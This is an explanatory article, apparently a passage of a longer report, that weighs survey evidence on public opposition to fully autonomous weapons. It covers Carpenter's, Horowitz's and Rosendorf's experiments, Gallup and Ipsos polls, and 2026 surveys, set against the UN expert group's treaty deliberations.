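As of early December 2026, states are drafting a text but have not begun negotiating a treaty. The expert group will meet for ten days in 2027, in March and from late August, and its 2028 report must recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The group must adopt the report by consensus, so any member can block the recommendation.

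## The sceptics' case: the answer depends on the question

Sceptics accept that most people object when Ipsos asks them about fully autonomous weapons, but they doubt that governments can learn much from this. Few respondents have thought about the subject, and the Ipsos question gave them no reason why an army might want such a weapon. Support rises, in some surveys to a majority, when the question includes a reason, such as a lower risk to soldiers or civilians, or a rival that already has the technology. Any government that wanted to deploy the weapons would give the public such reasons, so the 61% opposition may be a first reaction that wouldn't last through a real debate.

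The main experiments on this question are old. Researchers ran them in the United States between 2013 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The surveys from 2025 and 2026 are newer, but none repeats the Ipsos question.

### The label

Some critics accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots". Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the charge in May 2013, a month after the Campaign's public launch. YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans online. In *How Do Americans Feel about Fully Autonomous Weapons?*, Carpenter (2013) reported that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure. When asked a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

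Carpenter also randomised the wording, so that some people read about "killer robots" and others about "fully autonomous weapons". Her university's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that she found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. But the test could have detected only a fairly large effect. The margin of error was 3.6 points for the whole sample and, if half the respondents saw each label, about 7 points for the difference between the groups.

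The label "killer robots" therefore can't explain a lead of 55% to 26%, though it might explain a few points of it. Ipsos never used the phrase in its question anyway. It did add the word "lethal" in 2018, and a test like Carpenter's could easily miss an effect as small as that one word might have.

### Effectiveness, soldiers and accidents

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, added context to a version of Carpenter's question. He presented survey results to the CCW in April 2015, as recorded in CNAS's *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), and published the experiment as *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016). Among respondents given no justification for the weapons, 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support was higher among respondents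 who read that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives.

Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say the weapons offend the public conscience. He used a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the population. When he gave respondents no context, his result was still fairly close to Carpenter's.

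Horowitz explained in a follow-up essay, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), that he had wanted to see how far the opposition stretched. If people had still opposed the weapons after reading that they would save soldiers, he would have counted that as especially strong evidence of public opposition. He also pointed out that a question about autonomous weapons alone doesn't show whether autonomy made any difference to the answer, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. This is a fair criticism of the Ipsos question, which offered no other weapon for comparison.

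A later experiment did offer one. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander suspected that there was a training camp in a village and could send either a drone whose human pilot would choose the target by remote control or one whose target a computer program would choose. When respondents knew nothing about the drones' accuracy, only 7% preferred the autonomous one.

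Other groups also read how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, according to data from earlier operations. When the risk was equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone (the number of people who chose it divided by the number who chose the remote-controlled one) doubled, which implies that the share choosing it rose from 7% to roughly 13%. When the remote-controlled drone was slightly more likely to make this mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies a share of about 60%. A much larger advantage in accuracy added little.

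Responsibility mattered less. Telling one group that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians made no significant difference. But in a separate sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone.

Rosendorf and colleagues measured concern for human dignity by surveying 836 of the original respondents again a month later. They asked, for example, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who scored high on this measure were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many still chose it when it was more accurate. In the separate sample, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, although 41% thought killing by a program was less ethical. Of the three factors, the risk of accidents had the strongest link to people's choices.

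This seems to conflict with the Ipsos polls, in which 66% of opponents chose the moral objection and fewer than half chose technical failure. But Ipsos let people tick reasons on a list, where they could choose a principle without giving anything up for it, while the experiment shows which facts changed people's choices.

Moral objections and concerns about accuracy also overlap for many people. Carpenter reported on Good Authority in 2014 that three of the four most common themes in opponents' own explanations were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. A person who thinks a machine lacks the judgement to spare a civilian has a moral objection, but better technology could weaken it.

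The drone experiment also gives the campaigners more support than its conclusion suggests. When both drones were equally accurate, nearly nine in ten people still wanted the human pilot. Fear of accidents can't explain that preference unless people disbelieved the figures they had just read.

Respondents also had no option to call off the strike. Someone who wants a treaty against autonomous weapons might still pick the drone that kills fewer villagers if those are the only choices. Rosendorf and colleagues predict that the public will support the weapons if they prove more reliable than human-operated ones, but their evidence shows only that people prefer the more accurate of two drones.

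### Rivals

In The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz also argued that the public's moral qualms "go away" once adversaries are developing and deploying the technology. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reported more recent Gallup polling, in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked what the United States should do if other countries developed them first, 53% supported developing the weapons and 32% were opposed.

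Gallup interviewed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Strong support rose by 13 points in the second scenario, so the change went beyond people moving from mild opposition to mild approval. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology, which had about as much stake in this result as the Campaign had in the Ipsos results.

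Gallup's respondents probably found its scenario plausible, since 87% of them thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Yet many of these people must have opposed the weapons until the question mentioned rivals, which suggests that they hadn't connected the weapons with that threat. The sceptics would expect this of opinions formed on the spot.

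The 53% is weaker evidence about a treaty. A person can want the United States to match China's weapons and still prefer that neither country had any, which is the usual argument for arms control. Gallup's second question shows that few Americans favour giving up the weapons unilaterally. That result would count against a treaty mainly if rivals refused to join or seemed likely to cheat, which is a real possibility given Russia's resistance to negotiations.

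### Surveys since 2020

Ipsos surveyed 27 countries for Lex International in September and October 2024. This survey is the closest thing to a fourth poll in the series, but it covered development as well as use, so a difference between its results and the 61% recorded in 2020 would not by itself show that opinions had changed.

Jungherr and colleagues took a different approach, asking respondents to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Ipsos interviewed 9,000 internet users in nine countries for the study, starting in late January 2026. The mildest use was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield with no human involved. The defence system was the least accepted use in every country, but its average rating fell below the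 midpoint only in the United Kingdom.

The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint of its 1 to 7 scale as 3.5 instead of 4. The finding about the United Kingdom only makes sense with the correct figure, because the British average of 3.89 is below 4 but above 3.5. Even then, the result is marginal, since the British average has a sampling error of about ±0.14 and the true average may be at the midpoint.

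Respondents in the same survey also rated, again from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The table shows the two averages next to the 2020 Ipsos result.

| Country | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | Opposed to use, Ipsos 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 5.52 | 56% |
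| Germany | 4.15 | 5.65 | 68% |
| Finland | 4.22 | 5.43 | – |
| United States | 4.31 | 5.15 | 55% |
| France | 4.42 | 5.39 | 47% |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.73 | 59% |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.71 | 66% |
| China | 4.98 | 4.98 | 53% |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.36 | – |

In all nine countries, the average respondent agreed that using such weapons is morally unacceptable, yet in eight of them the average respondent also leaned towards calling one such weapon appropriate. Spain ranked second for moral objection and third for acceptance. This pattern may be the sceptics' best evidence, because both answers come from the same survey and respondents got no new information about the weapon's performance between the two questions.

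Several features of the questions help explain the contradiction. The system in the first column is defensive and destroys only enemy units, so no civilians are involved. Calling something appropriate for an army may also be a weaker endorsement than supporting it. The second column probably exaggerates moral objection, because people tend to agree with statements in surveys.

Missing answers probably raise the averages in the first column as well. About a third of French respondents gave the defence system no rating, similar to the 30% who were unsure in France in 2020. Across the survey, people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to rate none of the six uses, so the averages leave out a disproportionate number of likely opponents.

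None of this shows whether opinion has shifted since 2020. Britain was less opposed than Spain in the last Ipsos poll and is much less accepting here, but the different questions could explain that reversal as easily as a shift in opinion could.

The survey does suggest what shapes people's views. Respondents who thought AI beneficial for society were much more accepting of the autonomous defence system, by about 0.7 points on the scale for each standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in that belief. Moral opposition to autonomous weapons was associated with a drop in acceptance of about 0.2 points per standard deviation, and had almost no link to the average rating of all six uses. If the first relationship is causal, opinion on these weapons could change, regardless of what campaigners or generals say, as people's everyday experience of AI changes.

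In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon barred use of the model. In a US poll taken on 25 February and published by the think tank ITIF (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, while 29% would require them to give the military full access. More Democrats (58%) than Republicans (43%) favoured letting companies set limits.

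Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group that wants limits on military AI, commissioned a second poll. Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, and 73% wanted a human to approve lethal force.

The 73% is the more relevant figure because the February question was about who should set the limits, and it combined weapons with surveillance of Americans, which many people would oppose on other grounds. Both polls also took place while news coverage presented autonomous weapons as something a company had refused to help build, and this probably pushed answers towards restriction.

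### The campaigners' reply

Carpenter answered Horowitz in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She objected that his scenarios treated it as fact that the weapons work and save soldiers' lives, which is much of what the two sides dispute. She cited research by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, which found that support for drone strikes fell when poll questions stopped assuming that the strikes were legal and effective, and fell further when the questions mentioned civilian casualties.

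Horowitz conceded that he had not tested a scenario in which autonomous weapons performed worse than others, which he expected would have increased opposition. He left it out because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed. Rosendorf and colleagues never made the autonomous drone the less accurate one either. In a real debate the public would hear both favourable and unfavourable context. The experiments show that favourable context raises support, but they provide little evidence of how far unfavourable context would lower it.

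Carpenter's deeper objection was that the purpose of a conscience is to resist convenient reasons. She noted that some Americans will accept torture if they are told in a poll question that it will stop a bomb, but that a majority opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had made a related point to Horowitz at the CCW, saying in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (Asaro, 2015) that public opinion is not the same as public conscience. But if a poll showing support is not evidence about the public conscience, it is hard to see why a poll showing opposition should be.

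Campaigners have stronger evidence in the pattern across surveys. When Americans were given no justification for the weapons, opponents outnumbered supporters in Carpenter's survey, Horowitz's, all three Ipsos polls and Gallup's, although the questions differed and the surveys spanned 12 years. People also repeatedly singled out autonomous lethal force. They ranked it last of six uses in nine countries, and most preferred a human pilot to an equally accurate machine.

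Horowitz replies that no question is free of context. Ipsos, for example, told respondents that the UN was reviewing moral and legal issues. In 2016 he suggested that researchers next test arguments for and against the weapons, and do so outside the United States. Ten years later, Jungherr and colleagues were still asking for similar experiments that varied the level of human oversight and the results on the battlefield.
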